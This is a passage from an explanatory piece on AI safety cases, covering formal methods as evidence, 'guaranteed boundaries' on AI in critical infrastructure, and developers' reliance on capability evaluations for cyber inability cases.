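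Other specialists are more hopeful about formal evidence but promise little in the way of proofs about the models themselves. Lee and colleagues include formal methods among seven families of evidence for AI safety cases, alongside tests, expert judgement and operational data. Idaho National Laboratory's *Grounded Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence for National Security (GRAINS) Workshop Breakout Questions* (2026) suggests that formal methods could provide "guaranteed boundaries" on AI systems in critical infrastructure. Such a boundary limits what an AI system can do to a power grid, for example, without requiring a proof about the system's neural network.

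Frontier AI developers still rely on testing, as in Google DeepMind's framework. Lee and colleagues describe a published template for cyber inability cases that is centred on capability evaluations, because the behaviour of opaque models "must be empirically derived rather than analytically proven". To add a certificate to such a case, a developer would first have to add a claim that the certificate could support, such as the claim about suffixes.
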